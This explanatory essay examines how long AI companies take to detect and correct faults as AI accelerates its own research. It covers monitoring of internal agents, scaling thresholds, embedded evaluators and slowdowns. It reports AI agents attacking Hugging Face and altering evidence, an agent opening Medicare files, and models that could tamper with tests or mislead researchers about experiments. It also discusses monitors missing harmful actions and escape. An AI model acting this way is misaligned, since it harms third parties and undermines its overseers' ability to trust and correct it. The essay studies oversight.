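OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July, nine days after it began. In another case, an AI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later.

Several recent estimates have METR's time horizon doubling about every four months, or 122 days. In 84 days, a quantity that doubles at this rate grows by a factor of:

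2^(84/122) ≈ 1.6

At ten times today's pace, 84 days would bring as much progress as 840 days (2.3 years) do now. The same quantity would grow about 120-fold in that time.

A safeguard at Anthropic failed for even longer. Between May 2025 and April 2026, some traffic from outside contractors, who collect people's ratings of Anthropic's models, bypassed the filters that look for dangerous biological requests. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* reports that this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later ran all of it through its checks and found 1,197 conversations of possible concern. Staff read those that were not deliberate tests of its defences and found no clear case of someone gaining significant help towards a weapon. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk, because it had believed for months that the protection was working.

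| Event | Delay | Growth if doubling takes four months | Equivalent at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack began; OpenAI traced it | 9 days | 1.05 times | 3 months |
| Anthropic published its August risk report; METR published its review | 83 days | 1.6 times | 2.3 years |
| Agent opened Medicare files; Australia heard | 84 days | 1.6 times | 2.3 years |
| Biological filter failed; Anthropic found out | about 11 months | 6.7 times | 9 years |

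The nine days at OpenAI seem to have been spent mostly on technical work. Investigators had to connect an attack on another company with the activity of 1,200 agents, some of which had tried to alter the evidence. Faster tools could shorten that work considerably.

Anthropic's eleven-month delay was largely organisational. Once staff knew which traffic was bypassing the filter, they could re-examine 133 million exchanges by computer, so the hard part was discovering that anything was wrong. Someone could have found the problem on the first day by sending a forbidden request along each route and checking whether the filter caught it.

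METR's review involved difficult technical work, but much of the delay came from how Anthropic and METR had arranged it. METR had to gain access, interview staff and let Anthropic remove confidential material. The resulting report described models from the middle of July.

The two Medicare dates alone can't separate a delay in noticing the intrusion from a delay in reporting it. Better monitoring might prevent a delay in noticing, which would be partly technical. Telling a government takes only hours, so a delay in reporting would be entirely organisational, and a legal deadline would help more than better software.

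These four cases suggest that much of the delay is hard for cleverer AI to remove, but they don't establish a typical reaction time. They leave out faults that nobody has found, whose delays are still growing, and small ones that staff fixed the same day without telling anyone. Organisations may also move faster in an emergency.

### Thresholds for self-improvement

A company can decide faster if it settles beforehand what evidence should trigger stronger precautions. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic could reach the policy's threshold for automated research. One is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make two years' worth of normal progress in one year.

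"Normal" here covers both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues. The second route matters because progress can speed up greatly while people still do some of the research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked this possibility when it argued in February that the risk from automated research was very low.

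Anthropic's assessment changed quickly in the autumn, as it revised the documents it had filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic reports an acceleration of less than two times |
| 26 October | It warns investors that it may not recognise an acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened, and that it may soon meet the threshold |
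| 5 November | METR publishes its findings |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. If those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, as METR thought plausible, 118 days passed before Anthropic acknowledged it, long enough for METR's time horizon to almost double. But Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it in July.

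Anthropic based its November decision on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Relying on expectations makes sense because test scores lag behind the research that produced them, and a company that waits for the scores loses months. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when.

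Outside judgments differ too. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Ord suggests that some of the apparent acceleration was a one-off gain from an unusually large training run, and 80,000 Hours reports that allowing for this reduces the factor to about 1.4. That would put Anthropic well below the threshold, at least if it counted only progress already made.

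The policy does not require Anthropic to stop when it crosses the threshold. It includes a plan, called "eyes on everything", to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models are aligned, and in-house testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. After announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications.

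Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action because Anthropic can change it at any time. He thinks its most useful parts are the regular risk reports and the requirement that senior executives, the board and the trust that oversees the company approve large advances. The reports are due every three to six months. In that time, a quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.8, so even a report delivered on time may soon be out of date.

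OpenAI rates individual models rather than its overall pace. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, making it the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, fell below that level. The tests included finding out why OpenAI's past experiments had failed, writing faster code for its chips, and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. Mowshowitz considers the tests too few to give a full picture, but adequate when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

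The High rating did not delay the release. OpenAI says it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened its containment of models during internal training and testing. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting that the model had reached the threshold, but doubts that these measures would be enough when they mattered most.

OpenAI's approach can give an earlier warning than a measure of overall progress, because researchers can test a model as soon as it exists. For this risk, though, the important date is when staff start using the model for research, not when the public can buy it. OpenAI had already been using GPT-6.2 Astra internally. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either cover such internal use poorly or don't specify what companies should measure.

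### Automated monitoring

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made that month. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would have taken about 17,000 people working full time, so software has to do nearly all of the monitoring.

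One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A second monitor reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand. Human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week.

When the first monitor detects a fault, noticing it and acting on it take almost no time, so human review becomes the slowest step. If the number of agents grew tenfold and nothing else changed, reviewers would receive 500 urgent cases a week. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, but they would need to understand research that agents were doing faster than anyone could follow.

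The published counts leave out whatever the monitors missed. Suppose a system makes a billion decisions a month, one in ten million is seriously harmful, and the monitor stops 99% of the harmful ones. That would be 100 harmful decisions a month, and one would still get through. That may be acceptable if people can find and reverse it later, but not if it allows a system to escape. OpenAI reports that some of its monitoring works less well on GPT-6.2 Astra than on the previous model.

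Monitors therefore need testing by people trying to defeat them. METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's agents. Repeating such tests with each new generation of models would show whether the monitors were keeping up, but each round would take time, which would be scarce in a fast takeoff.

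### AI doing alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI pursue the aims that people intend. If AI can speed up every kind of research equally, it should speed up alignment research too, and supervisors might keep pace with the systems they supervise. Some early evidence supports this idea. Chan and colleagues cite work from April 2026 in which AI systems, without human help, found better solutions to one safety problem than human experts had. The problem was how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, which researchers have turned into a task with a numerical score.

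Other alignment problems are harder to score. A computer can't easily check whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, or how the model would act given the chance to take control. AI does best at research with clear measures of success, and capability research has more of these than alignment research does. AI could therefore speed up both while alignment research fell further behind.

Companies can compensate by giving alignment more resources. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work, according to Business Today. Within the research that AI itself was driving, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Even so, a company that wanted to speed up alignment research could shift a lot of compute to it from other research.

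Extra compute doesn't shorten steps that take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months and takes four months to study each one's faults. Three of those months are work that AI can speed up, and the fourth is slow tests and human decisions that it can't. If AI makes both model-building and the first three months of study ten times as fast, a new model arrives every 18 days but each study takes 39 days, so two more models arrive before the study of the first is finished.

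A more basic difficulty is that the AI models doing the research might have the faults they are looking for. OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes how a model could alter the code or results of a test, produce unsuitable training data, or mislead people about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but if it got past the checks, it could weaken the safeguards on later models.

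One defence is to have a different model check the work. If two checkers each miss one fault in ten, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same fault one time in a hundred. But models that learned from similar text by similar methods probably share some blind spots, so the pair would miss somewhere between one fault in a hundred and one in ten. People can also repeat the most important experiments themselves, if they still know how. Chan and colleagues warn that staff who are less involved in research may lose the expertise to spot problems, and they consider the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem.

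### Evaluators inside the company

METR gathered its evidence on Anthropic over 11 weeks. An outside evaluator based permanently inside the company could see the same data as it appeared, and would not have to relearn how the company works for each evaluation. Chan and colleagues compare this arrangement to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and to the government office that supervises national banks. They also propose that companies report standard figures to governments and auditors, including how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their algorithms are improving.

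Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has agreed to accept embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do. This would mainly help outsiders notice problems sooner. How much faster the company then corrected them would depend on the evaluators' powers. METR could freely share its broad conclusions about risk, but it could publish only part of the evidence for them, and it had no authority to stop a training run. An embedded evaluator with the same limits might discover a fault within a day and then spend weeks persuading the company to act.

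Publicity may supply some of the missing pressure. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. But Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that the threshold might be close, so the timing doesn't prove that METR prompted the declaration.

### Slowing down

If research slowed to half its current speed, AI would advance only as much during an 84-day delay as it now does in 42 days. A two-week pause would have covered the nine days OpenAI needed to trace the attack on Hugging Face, but only a sixth of the 84 days that passed before Australia heard about the Medicare files.

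In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to improve their models more slowly and use the extra time well, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, as The Indian Express reports, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

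On Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, Anthropic would accept only an industry-wide slowdown, and its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he also relays the criticism that the current version of the company's safety policy abandoned earlier commitments that Anthropic would slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's founders do tell investors that safe development may require a slower pace, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

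But Anthropic's financial commitments mean it needs better products to sell. Observer reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

A company could still gain something by slowing down alone. If a leader six months ahead halved its pace while its rivals kept theirs, the rivals would take a year to catch up. The leader could use that year to test its models more carefully and correct their faults. After that, the rivals would set the pace, and any safety methods the leader had discovered would help only if the rivals adopted them.

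A general slowdown would avoid this problem, but it would need rules and a way to check that everyone was obeying them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how far AI's abilities may increase within a given period, along with methods for verifying agreements and procedures for pausing particular work in data centres. The condition at the start of this section gives one way to set such a limit. Suppose correction takes 84 days, and a correction still works if ability has grown by no more than 30%. Ability must then take at least 222 days to double:

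84 ÷ log₂(1.3) ≈ 222

That is a little over seven months, close to the rate at which METR's time horizon grew in its early years. The 30% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much a system can change before a typical correction stops working. If companies could correct faults in nine days, the same rule would allow faster progress, with a doubling every 24 days.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that slowing down would delay medical and other benefits, and that a government might misuse its powers by holding back every company except one it favoured. Rival states might also suspect each other of continuing in secret. Agreeing on rules to deal with these problems would take time. If AI were already advancing at ten times today's pace, a year of negotiation would allow as much progress as ten years do now. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare the rules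 and the means of enforcing them before they are needed.
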